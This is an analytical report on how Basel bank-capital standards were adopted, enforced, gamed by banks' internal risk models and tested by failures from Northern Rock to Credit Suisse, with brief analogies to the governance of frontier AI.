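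Since 2012 the Basel Committee has graded its members through the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. It publishes reports that compare each jurisdiction's regulations with the agreed text (Basel Committee 2025). The four grades are compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant and non-compliant. Assessors examined every member's capital rules between 2012 and 2016 and the 30-day liquidity rule between 2014 and 2017. From 2018 to 2025 they covered the rule on stable funding over one year and the large exposures framework, which limits how much a bank can have at stake with any one customer.

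In December 2014 the Committee graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant". One of the main faults was an exemption for certain derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a currency. Under Basel III, banks must hold capital against the risk that these contracts will lose value as the other party's finances weaken. European legislators had exempted contracts with most non-financial companies so that a manufacturer, for example, could still insure itself cheaply against currency movements. Despite the failing grade, the exemption was still there when they revised the law ten years later.

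The UK received better grades. Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (December 2025) reported that the country was "largely compliant" on both stable funding and large exposures, one notch below the top grade. These were the last reports in the round, so the Committee finished checking the stable funding rule almost eight years after 2018, when members had promised to start applying it.

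Most faults that assessors find are smaller than the EU's exemption, and governments do correct them. According to *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, national authorities had addressed most of the 98 flaws the Committee identified in their versions of Basel III, though some countries were slow. The grades probably helped, but a government can easily correct a drafting error that nobody at home wants to defend, whereas the EU's exemption had supporters and survived.

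These grades also cover only the written rules, not how strictly a supervisor applies them. The Committee has separately studied how banks calculate their risk-weighted assets, but says it can't assess the results under the new rules until members finish putting them into effect. It has started a new round of grading on the leverage ratio and the revised risk weights. The first reports were due in the last quarter of 2026, and the last are due in 2030.

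The FSB runs peer reviews, some covering one country and others covering all members on one subject. The first, from December 2009 to March 2010, compared members' rules on pay at financial firms. IATP, an American non-profit organisation, points out that the FSB can "name and shame" in its reports. *Global Financial Networked Governance* (Knaack, 2023) describes how the FSB uses public reputation to press members to comply. According to Knaack, all members quickly adopted some FSB reforms, but the overall record is uneven.

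The FSB works by consensus, so a member that dislikes a finding can press for softer wording. The FSB has been blunter with non-members. In 2011 it published a list of jurisdictions that were not cooperating with its effort to promote standards on sharing information between supervisors. The only two on the list, Libya and Venezuela, were not members.

Bill Bratton, reviewing Brummer's book for the online law journal Jotwell, accepts that reputation restrains regulators but doubts that anyone can rely on it. He compares regulators to American company managers in the 1980s. Companies had spent decades building reputations for keeping unwritten promises to workers and lenders, but managers suddenly abandoned those promises when the costs and benefits changed.

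### The IMF and the World Bank

Unlike the Basel Committee and the FSB, the IMF and the World Bank can lend to governments that badly need money. Their assessments of financial regulation therefore carried weight in Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand, which borrowed during the Asian crisis.

Much of the reform those countries promised was cosmetic. Verdier, following Andrew Walter, describes three ways a government can adopt a rule and still undermine it. Ministers can tell supervisors to be lenient with banks, officials can enforce the rule weakly, and firms can break it without punishment. In East Asia, banks manipulated their accounts to evade new capital rules, and regulators ignored breaches of the limits on lending to insiders.

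The IMF was badly placed to stop this. Its assessors had few ways to uncover what local officials and banks wanted to hide, and critics accused them of ticking boxes. The IMF also had strong reasons not to declare one of its own borrowers in breach. Verdier cites research by Marcel Fratzscher and Julien Reynaud, who found that the IMF's assessments were more favourable for countries that owed it a lot of money. When assessors noticed failures, they often mentioned them only gently, in confidential reports.

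Rich countries seldom borrow from the IMF, so this pressure has little effect on the governments that supervise most of the world's largest banks. FSB members have promised to undergo IMF and World Bank assessments, but for a country that needs no loan, the findings are only advice.

### What comparisons between countries found

*Compliance and International Soft Law* (Ho, 2002) is the broadest test of these explanations. It looked for economic and political characteristics that predicted which of 107 countries implemented the 1988 Accord. Market forces explained part of the pattern, which supports Brummer's view that reputation with investors matters. The most consistent finding was that democracies were more likely to implement the Accord. There was also some evidence that corruption and divided government made implementation less likely.

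Ho also found that countries that had been through banking crises were less likely to implement the Accord. Crises repeatedly led to new Basel standards, but those crises hit countries with the power to make others follow. Elsewhere, a government whose banks have just lost most of their capital would find it very expensive to require them to hold more, and may prefer to wait.

This comparison cannot establish that democracy itself causes compliance. It is also weak evidence of whether supervisors enforced the rule after adopting it, which matters because cosmetic compliance can be hard to detect. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 100 and capital of 8, exactly the minimum. If loans worth 3 on its books will never be repaid, but its supervisor lets it value them in full, the bank still reports a ratio of 8% although its real capital is only 5.

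*Compliance with international regulatory regimes* (Chey 2006) examines whether Japan, South Korea and Taiwan followed the purpose of the Basel Accord as well as its letter between 1988 and 2003. All three formally complied for most of the period, but their compliance was cosmetic throughout in Japan and for much of the time in South Korea and Taiwan. Only Taiwan in the early 1990s and South Korea in the late 1990s and early 2000s came close to following both.

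Chey compared three possible causes of compliance: pressure from other countries that a breach would harm, from markets, and from within the country. All three helped produce formal compliance, but foreign governments and markets could not ensure real compliance, which required domestic pressure and authorities able to act on it. The outcome depended on whether the regulator was independent, who in the country would bear the costs, and whether the government could cope with banks that did not meet the standard.

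Three neighbouring countries are a small sample. Chey's finding that South Korea complied best after the Asian crisis also fits poorly with Walter's account of cosmetic reform in that period. Part of the explanation may be that Walter studied a wider set of reforms, including corporate governance rules that South Korea's business conglomerates fought hard, so the country could have complied with bank capital standards while evading those rules.

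Quillin's results also point to domestic causes. Countries tended to interpret the Accord about as strictly as they had regulated bank capital before 1988. The exceptions were mostly countries that had serious banking crises or faced pressure from private financial markets. The Accord may well have set a minimum standard, but governments largely kept their existing approaches above that minimum.

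How other governments treated Japan helps to decide between Brummer and Verdier. By the mid-1990s, foreign regulators knew that Japan was letting its banks greatly overstate their capital. Verdier thinks they probably tolerated this to let the banks recover, and because they no longer worried about Japanese competition. Germany let its banks count as capital a type of preferred share that the Accord did not permit. Other regulators could not make it stop, and many were under pressure to relax the rules themselves. Concern for their reputation among colleagues did little to make regulators follow the Accord once its sponsors had lost interest.

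### How much of Basel III is in force

Members promised to apply the last part of Basel III, including the output floor, from 1 January 2023, with up to five more years for some elements. The Basel Committee (2025) reported their progress by the end of September 2025, using percentages that cover 27 jurisdictions. The last row of the table comes from *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* (2025), another Risk.net article, which counted 28 jurisdictions.

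| Revised standard | Share of jurisdictions where it was in force, end of September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Credit risk | Around 80% |
| Operational risk | Around 80% |
| Output floor | Around 80% |
| Loss of value on derivatives when the other party weakens | Nearly 70% |
| Market risk | Nearly 40% |
| All the revised standards together | About a third |

In more than 40% of the jurisdictions, the final standards had come into force only in the previous 12 months. Seven of the 28 still had no draft rules for at least one of the revised standards, and India and Turkey had none of them fully in effect.

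Governments probably adopt some standards more slowly than others because the businesses they cover face more international competition. The rules on credit risk apply to ordinary lending, much of which stays within one country. Market risk rules apply to trading in shares, bonds and currencies, where a few large banks compete for the same customers in New York, London and the European financial centres and can move business between them. A government that applies the rules first therefore risks losing trading to other countries. The EU postponed its market risk rules in 2024 and again in 2025, largely because the United States had not settled its own. The derivatives standard affects many of the same trading businesses, which may help explain why its adoption also lags. Market risk rules are also unusually complicated, so competition is unlikely to be the only cause of the delays.

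By March 2026, about 75% of members had implemented the outstanding reforms or would "shortly" do so, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with September's 80%, because the September figures covered one standard at a time, while the March figure appears to treat the reforms as a package and includes countries that had not quite finished. The other members had told the Committee their plans. Among the large jurisdictions, the EU had applied most of the package since 2025 and the Bank of England had issued its final rules in January 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* (2026), while American regulators published new proposals only on 19 March.

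### Which pressures matter most

Governments follow these standards mainly because the officials who agree to them can make rules at home, so they can turn an agreement into law without a second political battle. This mechanism also depends least on a powerful sponsor. Some regulators go further than the standard requires. In November 2011, before Basel III had taken effect anywhere, Sweden's central bank announced that large Swedish banks would need capital of 10% of risk-weighted assets from 2013 and 12% from 2015, in a stricter class of capital than the basic 8% rule demanded. Sweden had its own reasons to worry about its banks and needed no pressure from abroad.

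In 1987, control over market access led Japan and Germany to change their positions, the clearest case of reluctant governments doing so. But this control works only when powerful states want the rule, and the United States and Britain lost interest in uniform capital standards once their own banks had rebuilt their capital. IMF pressure also depends on powerful states, because the IMF's largest government contributors pushed it to promote financial standards. IMF pressure also works only on countries that need to borrow.

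Grades, peer reviews and market pressure can operate without such a sponsor, but they mainly affect a country's rules on paper. Brummer is right that these pressures exist, and Ho's results suggest that they helped the Accord to spread. Verdier better explains why they failed to change Japan's lenient supervision and the EU's exemption, where governments preferred to protect their own banks or companies. For frontier AI, it therefore matters which national authorities could put an agreed standard into force, and whether they would want to.

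## Did the standards make banks safer?

A government can apply a standard faithfully and still have unsafe banks if the standard measures risk badly. Banks hold much more capital now than they did in 1988 or 2008, and the Basel standards probably explain part of the increase. But several banks met the standards shortly before they failed. Basel II also let large banks estimate their own risks, and a detailed study of German banks found that these estimates were too low.

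### Capital ratios after 1988

The average ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets at major G10 banks rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, according to *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999). The Basel Committee commissioned this review of more than 130 research papers before it began to revise the first Accord.

Capital ratios rose most in countries whose banks had started near or below the 8% minimum, as one would expect if the rule caused the increase. But investors may have been demanding more capital anyway, and a common ratio made it easier for them to compare banks. The average also includes Japanese banks, whose supervisors let them overstate their capital. Better evidence comes from studies of individual banks in the United States and elsewhere, which found that weakly capitalised banks rebuilt their capital faster when supervisors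 applied a requirement firmly.

A bank can raise its capital ratio by finding more capital or by lending less. In their review, Jackson and colleagues concluded that banks did whichever was cheaper, which in a recession was often lending less. There was some evidence that pressure on capital reduced lending to American property developers and small companies in the early 1990s. Jackson and colleagues did not try to weigh the reduction in lending against the benefit of fewer bank failures.

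The ratios also became less informative as more banks sold their safest loans and kept the riskier ones. This practice later prompted Basel II. In Europe, new issues of securities backed by loans and similar assets grew from $8.5 billion in 1995 to more than $41 billion in 1997. Banks had other reasons for these sales, but Jackson and colleagues thought that for some banks the practice was starting to undermine "even the meaningfulness" of the ratio.

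### Banks that met the rules and failed

The British bank Northern Rock failed in September 2007, and the American investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers followed in March and September 2008. According to *Reframing International Financial Regulation After the Global Financial Crisis*, a law journal article, all three had counted as fully compliant with Basel II.

Northern Rock is the most awkward case for the Committee. In June 2007 the British regulator approved the bank's internal models, which lowered its capital requirement. The bank responded in July by announcing a 30% dividend increase. Less than two months later it needed an emergency loan from the Bank of England. Bear Stearns still had more capital than required when its cash and other liquid assets fell from about $18 billion to $2 billion within a few days. Lehman reported a tier 1 capital ratio of about 11%, against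 a minimum of 4%, five days before it filed for bankruptcy.

All three banks depended on short-term borrowing that lenders stopped renewing, and Basel II had no minimum requirement for liquidity. Their capital ratios were also slow to reflect losses, because a bank's reported capital falls only when the bank records that its assets have lost value.

These failures show that a bank's capital ratio under either Accord was a poor guide to whether it would survive the next few months. They don't show that Basel II caused the crisis, because banks had made most of the bad loans before it applied to them. European banks started using it only in 2007 and 2008, and American commercial banks were still under the first Accord.

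### How a model sets a bank's capital requirement

Under Basel II's "internal ratings-based" approach, a bank estimates its risks, and a formula written by the Basel Committee converts those estimates into a capital requirement. The Committee's paper *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the reasoning behind the formula. For a loan to a company, the calculation has six steps.

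1. The bank gives the company a rating and estimates the probability of default (PD) for that rating, meaning the share of such companies that default in an average year.
2. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan that the bank would lose if the company defaulted. Under the simpler "foundation" version of the approach, the Committee fixes this figure, and Basel II put it at 45% for an ordinary unsecured loan. Under the "advanced" version, the bank estimates it.
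3. The formula assigns the company a correlation, R, which stands for how closely its fortunes follow those of the whole economy.
4. The formula uses R to work out how likely the company would be to default in a terrible year, one so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse.
5. Multiplying this stressed probability by the LGD gives the loss to expect in the terrible year. The formula then subtracts the loss to expect in an average year, which the bank should already cover through its interest rates and the money it sets aside for bad loans. Capital has to cover the rest.
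6. A final adjustment raises the requirement for longer loans, since a company has more time to get into difficulty.

For a company with annual sales of at least €50 million, steps 3 to 5 look like this:

R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD)

Stressed PD = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)]

Capital = LGD × (stressed PD − PD)

N is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, and G is its inverse. The second line is based on the idea that a company defaults when its assets fall below what it owes. G(PD) marks how far the assets would have to fall. The term with 0.999 represents a shock to the economy of about 3.1 standard deviations, which brings every borrower closer to default at once.

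The table shows the formula applied to a loan with a 45% LGD, first with an estimated PD of 1% and then with one of 0.5%. Loss and capital are percentages of the loan.

| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the economy (R) | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Stressed PD | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in the terrible year | 6.31% | 4.40% |
| Loss in an average year | 0.45% | 0.23% |
| Capital before the maturity adjustment | 5.86% | 4.17% |
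| Capital for a loan of two and a half years | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Resulting risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |

The risk weights match the Committee's table of *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). Under the 1988 Accord, both loans would have had a risk weight of 100% and a capital requirement of 8%.

Halving the estimated probability of default therefore cuts the capital requirement by 29% before the maturity adjustment and by 25% after it, even if nothing about the company has changed. The percentage reduction is larger for safer borrowers. Cutting an estimate from 2% to 1% lowers the risk weight by a fifth, but cutting it from 0.1% to 0.05% lowers it by a third.

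A supervisor would find it hard to prove that the lower estimate was wrong. Suppose a bank has 200 borrowers whose true probability of default is 1%. Two should default in an average year, but even if defaults are independent of each other, there is about a 40% chance that one or none will, which is consistent with an estimate of 0.5%. Several years of data would help, but defaults cluster in recessions, so a run of good years can make even a low estimate look cautious. The supervisor also depends on the bank for much of the data and analysis, as a government would depend on AI companies if they tested their own models.

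The Committee chose the one-in-a-thousand standard partly to leave a margin for errors in banks' estimates. Such a margin works well when some banks estimate too high and others too low, but less well when every bank gains by estimating low.

The formula also assumes that each bank has spread its lending widely, so a loan requires the same capital even if the bank lends to only one industry or region. The Committee left such cases to national supervisors, who could demand more capital under the second "pillar" of Basel II.

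### What banks did with the freedom

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested whether German banks' risk estimates changed when capital requirements depended on them. Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, and only the largest banks adopted internal models, because running them was expensive. These banks moved their loans to the models one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimates and others for which it did not.

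Many German companies borrowed from more than one of these banks. One bank's loan to a company might be in a portfolio that had already moved to the new system, while another bank's loan to the same company was in a portfolio still waiting for approval. Both banks had to estimate how likely the company was to default within a year, so their estimates should have been about the same on average. Instead, the estimates were 22% to 29% lower for loans under the new system, where they determined how much capital the bank needed. For a typical borrower, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

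The banks seem to have known that the loans were riskier than their estimates implied. On average, they charged higher interest rates on the loans in the approved portfolios than on the others. The understatement was worst on loans to safe-looking companies, where the formula is steepest, and at banks short of capital, which are the cases where banks had most to gain from it. Banks also understated risk more under the advanced version of the approach, which lets them estimate more of the inputs.

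The problem lay mainly in new lending. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimated PD hardly changed. But by 2010, estimates fell short of actual default rates by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A model may have worked well on past loans, but loan officers could now favour borrowers who looked safer in the model than they were.

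Behn and colleagues also calculated that required capital on the modelled loans would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher if it had reflected actual default rates. That is much more than the 12.5% to 17.5% gap found by comparing loans to the same company. However, the period, which ended in 2012, included a deep recession, and the simple total does not isolate the effect of the rule from other differences between the portfolios. The smaller figure is therefore better evidence of how the rule affected banks' estimates, while the larger one gives a rough idea of how much capital was missing.

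The reform also helped the largest banks grow. Banks that adopted internal models increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not. Some of this lending may have benefited borrowers, and Behn and colleagues did not try to estimate whether the reform was harmful overall. Their evidence comes from one country, though banks elsewhere used the same formula and had the same reasons to keep their risk estimates low.

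The Basel Committee made its own comparison across countries by asking 32 large international banks to assess the same governments, banks and companies, and by studying supervisory data from more than 100 banks. The Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reports that banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. Because of these differences, a bank with a capital ratio of 10% on a typical set of estimates might report anything from 8% to 12%, though most banks fell within a narrower range.

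Most of the variation in average risk weights across the 100 banks arose because some banks owned safer assets, which should have lower weights. Some of the rest came from a lack of data. Banks disagreed most about the risk of lending to governments, which default so rarely that there are few cases to learn from. The comparison shows that investors could not rely on capital ratios alone to judge which of two banks was safer, but unlike the German study, it can't show which banks were wrong or whether they gained from their errors.

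### Did the large banks capture Basel II?

Some critics attribute the use of internal models to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much control over its regulators that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Ranjit Lall bases his case for this partly on timing. Large international banks, through a lobby group called the Institute of International Finance, gave the Committee their ideas while it was still deciding what kind of rule to write. Small banks and developing countries responded later to published drafts, when the main choices were difficult to reverse.

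Central bank governors did not oversee the Committee closely, which may have helped whoever persuaded its experts first. Alexander (2009), in *Global Financial Standard Setting, the G10 Committees, and International Economic Law*, quotes the economist Charles Goodhart as saying that the governors "frequently rubber-stamped" the Committee's papers because they lacked the time or desire to examine the text. Alexander argues that this way of making decisions led to a rule that put the world financial system at serious risk.

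Kevin Young reached a more qualified conclusion in *Transnational regulatory capture?* (2012), based on interviews and records of the negotiations. Young found that the banks' lobbyists had extraordinary access to the Committee but got their way on only some questions.

The formula contains examples of both. Large banks wanted permission to use complete models of their loan portfolios, which would have rewarded them for spreading their lending across industries and countries. The Committee refused and let them supply only the inputs to its own formula, which makes no allowance for a bank's particular mix of loans. But until the last public draft, in 2003, the Committee had wanted banks to hold capital against average losses as well as exceptional ones. Banks objected that they already covered average losses in other ways, and the Committee gave in. For the example loan with a 1% PD, this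 change lowers the requirement from 6.31% to 5.86%.

The Committee also said it wanted to keep total capital in the banking system roughly the same. When American regulators had 26 institutions test the rule in 2004 and 2005, the median institution's capital requirement fell by about 26%. The Committee later raised the formula's results by 6% to offset some of the expected drop. Officials under the banks' control would have had little reason to do this, but the increase was small compared with the drop.

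Young gives the better account of the negotiations, because regulatory capture can't explain the decisions that went against the banks. But Lall is right that the large banks gained. They lost the argument over complete models but won the right to supply the most important numbers, and the German evidence suggests that this was enough to benefit them.

### How the output floor limits the gains

The Committee expected from the start that some modelled requirements might fall too far, so it set temporary floors based on the 1988 rule. According to the Basel II text on the BIS website, these were 95% of the old requirement in the first year, then 90% and 80%. The permanent output floor of 2017 is instead 72.5% of the requirement under the revised standard method.

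The table shows how the floor affects a bank whose only assets are company loans like the one in the example. The standard method gives unrated companies a risk weight of 100%, so the floor is 72.5%. For simplicity, the table uses the Basel II formula without the changes the Committee made to it in 2017.

| Estimated PD | Modelled risk weight | Capital without the floor | Capital with the floor |
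|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 0.5% | 69.6% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| 0.25% | 49.5% | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.1% | 29.7% | 2.4% | 5.8% |

A bank that lowers its estimate from 1% to 0.5% still keeps most of the saving. Lowering it further gains the bank nothing. The floor therefore does little to stop moderate understatement, but it prevents extreme understatement from leaving a large bank with almost no capital against its loans.

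The floor applies to the bank's total, so low risk estimates on one set of loans can still reduce the capital it needs if its other models give results well above the floor. The floor also brings back some of the crudeness of the 1988 rule. A bank at the floor needs the same capital for a loan to an excellent unrated company as for a loan to a mediocre one, so it has less reason to prefer the excellent one. Banks in countries with very low mortgage losses, such as the Netherlands and Denmark, complained that the floor would penalise them for safe lending.

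The 2017 package included other limits on models. Banks may no longer use their own LGD estimates for large companies or other banks, and no company's PD may be lower than 0.05%. National supervisors can also demand extra capital when they find faults in a model. In *Severity over quantity*, Beyer and Kund studied such demands in the euro area. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), who later reviewed the evidence in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, see more promise in simpler rules such as the leverage ratio.

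The floor is too new for anyone to judge its results. The Committee's timetable raises it in steps from 50% in 2023 to the full 72.5% in 2028, and American regulators have refused to apply part of it. But it has probably cost banks less than they predicted. In 2017, 29 large international banks estimated how much the final Basel III rules would raise their minimum capital requirements. The median estimate was about 8%, and some banks expected increases of 20% to 50%. By the end of 2024, the median estimate was roughly zero and the extreme estimates had disappeared. Esho suspects that some banks changed what they owned and some had exaggerated the original figures.

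### Capital and liquidity under Basel III

The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) covers the rules members had applied by 2019, so it leaves out the output floor. It uses data on 377 banks from 26 jurisdictions. Between 2011 and 2021, the average CET1 ratio of the banks with continuous data rose from about 7% to about 13%. Their average leverage ratio, which banks can't improve by lowering their risk weights, rose from about 3.5% to about 6.5%. Both increases came mostly from new capital.

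To find out whether the rules had caused the increase, the Committee's researchers checked whether the banks with the lowest ratios had improved the most after their governments proposed the new rules. A bank that started with a CET1 ratio one percentage point lower than another's gained about 0.18 points more over the next five years. The effect was larger for the rule requiring banks to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress. The researchers found no such effect for the leverage ratio.

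This is modest evidence. Banks with unusually low ratios tend to move back towards the average anyway. The method also leaves out the increase that all banks shared, which was by far the largest part of the total. Basel III may well have caused much of that shared increase, since it applied to all of them, but frightened investors and stricter national rules may have done so too.

The evaluation found little sign of the harm that banks had warned about. Their cost of raising money fell, especially at the banks with the lowest initial ratios. The evaluation found some hints that these banks increased their lending more slowly than others, but total lending grew in most countries.

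The bigger problem is that the reformed system had hardly been tested. Most of the data come from the years before 2020, when economies were stable and interest rates were low. Banks came through the Covid-19 pandemic well, but governments were supporting their customers. The Committee was also judging its own work, although it admitted that it could not firmly conclude whether the bonds that count towards tier 1 capital would absorb losses as intended. It published the evaluation in December 2022, three months before two large banks failed.

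### The failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank with about $210 billion of assets, failed on 10 March 2023. It had taken large deposits from technology companies and bought long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and by the next morning they had asked for another $100 billion.

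American regulators had exempted SVB from some of the Basel III rules. After Congress relaxed the law in 2018, the Federal Reserve stopped applying the full liquidity rules to banks of SVB's size and type. The Federal Reserve's own review of the failure, published in April 2023, estimated that SVB would have fallen about 9% short of the 30-day liquidity requirement in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. The requirement would therefore have forced the bank to act some months earlier. But the 30-day test assumes that a bank loses a limited share of its deposits over a month, and SVB was about to lose some 85% in two days. No bank could have met withdrawals on that scale from liquid assets that only just satisfied the requirement.

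American exemptions from the Basel standard made SVB weaker, but full compliance would not have made it safe. SVB reported a CET1 ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022. American rules let it exclude about $2.5 billion of losses on bonds it might sell, which the Basel standard would have counted. Neither American rules nor the Basel standard counted a further $15 billion of losses on bonds SVB said it would hold until they matured, almost as much as its $16 billion of shareholders' equity. The Basel standard also sets no fixed minimum of capital against the risk that rising interest rates will reduce the value of a bank's long-term bonds, and leaves that to supervisors.

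Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had no such exemption from the liquidity rules and was on the FSB's list of G-SIBs. At the end of 2022 it reported a CET1 ratio of 14.1% and liquid assets equal to 144% of the 30-day requirement. But years of scandals and losses had damaged its reputation, and customers had withdrawn 138 billion Swiss francs of deposits in the last three months of that year. On 15 March 2023 the Swiss authorities said that the bank met the capital and liquidity requirements for systemically important banks. Four days later they arranged for its rival UBS to buy it for 3 billion francs, with large loans and guarantees from the central bank and the government.

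Those ratios also somewhat overstated the bank's strength. In 2017 the Swiss supervisor had given Credit Suisse's parent company a concession on how it valued its subsidiaries, and a parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2024 that this had concealed how weak the parent's capital was. Banks in other countries had received similarly lenient supervision after 1988, but Credit Suisse was one of the 30 or so banks that the FSB had singled out for the closest attention.

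Esho argues that "regulation can never be as risk-sensitive as supervision", and mentions the bank failures of March 2023 as a reminder that supervision must be strong. A supervisor can see managers losing control or customers leaving long before a bank's capital ratio falls. But a supervisor must also be willing to act against a bank that meets every published requirement, and the Swiss supervisor had few powers to do so.

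Credit Suisse's capital did help limit the damage. The authorities cancelled about 16 billion francs of the bonds that counted towards its tier 1 capital, and no depositor lost money. They had a plan to use the FSB's main remedy for a failing G-SIB, which is to convert the bank's other loss-absorbing debt into shares, but they judged a sale to UBS less dangerous for the financial system. No government has yet used that remedy on a G-SIB.

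## How much public attention did the rules receive?

The public gave almost no attention to the first Basel standards and little to most of the later ones. Legislators and banks gave them far more, and some of their disputes were loud. But salience means attention from ordinary voters, and banks and legislators can fight over a rule for years without most voters hearing of it.

### Why low attention tends to favour business

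In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Culpepper uses the term "quiet politics" for policy made with little public attention. He argues that organised managers usually win under these conditions because they are good at lobbying and legislators defer to their expertise. He considers campaign donations much less important.

His main evidence is the history of company takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These countries adopted very different rules on whether an outsider could buy a company against its managers' wishes. Neither the party in power nor alliances among interest groups explained the differences. In all four countries, the managers of large firms got the rules they wanted, often against substantial political opposition.

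*Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, describes how this worked in the Netherlands. In 1997 a former chief executive chaired the Peters Committee, which was to write a voluntary code for Dutch companies. Listed companies, pension funds and the stock exchange had seats, but trade unions did not. Companies essentially ignored the committee's forty recommendations. Scholars of corporate finance treat the outcome as a failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that the managers kept what they cared about most, their defences against takeovers.

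He uses executive pay as a contrast. Once high pay angered voters, politicians had a reason to take up the issue and journalists to learn the details, so managers lost much of their advantage.

Bank capital seems a good candidate for quiet politics because it is technical and most voters never think about it. Officials negotiated the 1988 Accord with little public attention, but it still imposed costs that many banks opposed, which the theory does not easily explain. One reason may be that central banks employ their own experts and depend less than legislators on what banks tell them. A later article, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021), discusses research showing that powerful Danish trade unions also do well out of deals made away from public view. Low attention therefore seems to favour organised groups that take part in the negotiations, which in banking include the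 regulators.

### From closed talks to hundreds of letters

Barr and Miller (2006), in *Global Administrative Law*, describe the talks behind the 1988 Accord as closed meetings without public input. The Committee did publish a draft in December 1987, but by then the United States, Britain and Japan had settled the most contested terms. The United States and the European Community then put the Accord into law with little further debate. The main public pressure had come earlier, from Congress, which in a 1983 Act told American regulators to seek higher capital standards abroad.

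The Committee consulted far more widely on Basel II, partly because banks demanded it. The table gives Barr and Miller's figures for the main rounds.

| Who consulted | What they consulted on | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee, 1999 | First outline of Basel II | More than 200 |
| Basel Committee, 2001 | Second draft, 541 pages with supporting documents | 259 |
| Basel Committee, 2003 | Third draft | 187 |
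| American regulators, 2003 | The third draft and how to apply it | 125 |
| European Commission, 2002 | How to apply Basel II in the EU | 115 |
| European Commission, 2003 | Draft of the EU directive | 128 |
| British regulator, 2003 | How to apply Basel II and the EU directive | 35 |

Large banks and their associations wrote most of the letters to Basel. Barr and Miller found just one community group among the 259 responses in 2001. The American consultation drew a wider range of respondents. More than 25 of its 125 responses came from community organisations, most of which worried about the effect on banks' investments in community development. But when the same American regulators asked for comments on draft guidance about risk models, they received 18 responses, almost all from large banks.

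A few hundred letters over several years is a lot for bank regulation, but it is hardly a public debate. The letters may still have influenced the rules. After the consultations, the Committee changed its treatment of small-business loans, operational risk and securities backed by loans. Barr and Miller say they cannot tell how much of this change came from the letters and how much from arguments among the regulators.

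### The Basel II hearings

Verdier's *US Implementation of Basel II* (2012) describes a contentious process, even though American regulators already had the legal power to adopt the Accord. Banks and regulators split into camps, Congress held numerous hearings, and regulators faced hostile questions and severe criticism. The Accord was long delayed and substantially changed.

A House subcommittee titled its February 2003 hearing "The New Basel Accord: Sound Regulation or Crushing Complexity?" Members of Congress worried most about competition. They asked whether foreign banks would gain an advantage over American ones, and large American banks using internal models over smaller banks that stayed on the 1988 rules. John LaFalce, formerly the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for banks, called the Basel process "fundamentally flawed" and "dangerous". William Isaac, a former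 chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), compared it to a runaway train. Both wrote in *American Banker*, a trade newspaper, which suggests they were addressing bankers and officials rather than voters.

The regulators also disagreed with one another in public. The Federal Reserve generally supported the Accord, while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, thought it far too complicated. The Comptroller, John Hawke, used the hearings to improve his bargaining position abroad, since a negotiator can cite an angry legislature at home as a reason to refuse concessions. He told a House subcommittee in June 2003 that Congress's involvement "will strengthen our position vis-à-vis the Basel Committee".

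*US/UK Basel divide highlighted*, an article in Risk.net, reports that European regulators and bankers reacted with disbelief to the tone of a later Senate hearing. The EU had already put Basel II into law, while American officials still had to argue for it.

American regulators decided to require Basel II only for about ten of the largest banks, and expected another ten or so to choose it. They postponed it in 2005 because their tests had shown a large fall in required capital, so it was not yet in force for American commercial banks when the financial crisis began. The hearings were mostly about competition, but they contributed to the delay, which probably kept those banks' capital requirements higher than they would have been under Basel II.

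### What public anger changed after 2008

The financial crisis made banks a major public issue in many countries. The G20 leaders discussed bank capital at their summits. In Pittsburgh in September 2009, they promised new international rules on its quality and quantity by the end of 2010, and the Basel Committee met that deadline.

As Culpepper's theory would predict, banks lost the main argument, which was over whether they should hold more capital. But the leaders set only the direction and the date, and officials in Basel still chose the definitions, the ratios and the slow timetable for applying them.

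Public anger had more direct effects on national measures that did not come from Basel standards. Culpepper cites research by Scott James on Britain. Once it was clear that the government would impose structural reforms on large banks, the banks stopped defending their common interests and each fought over the details that affected its own business. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government imposed heavy taxes on foreign banks and campaigned to return finance to national ownership, while continuing to make deals with German car companies.

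### Who holds the rule-makers to account?

Low public attention raises a question of accountability. The Basel Committee's members are mostly central bankers, whom governments protect from day-to-day political control. Congress can't threaten to cut the Federal Reserve's budget, because it pays its costs from the interest on its own investments.

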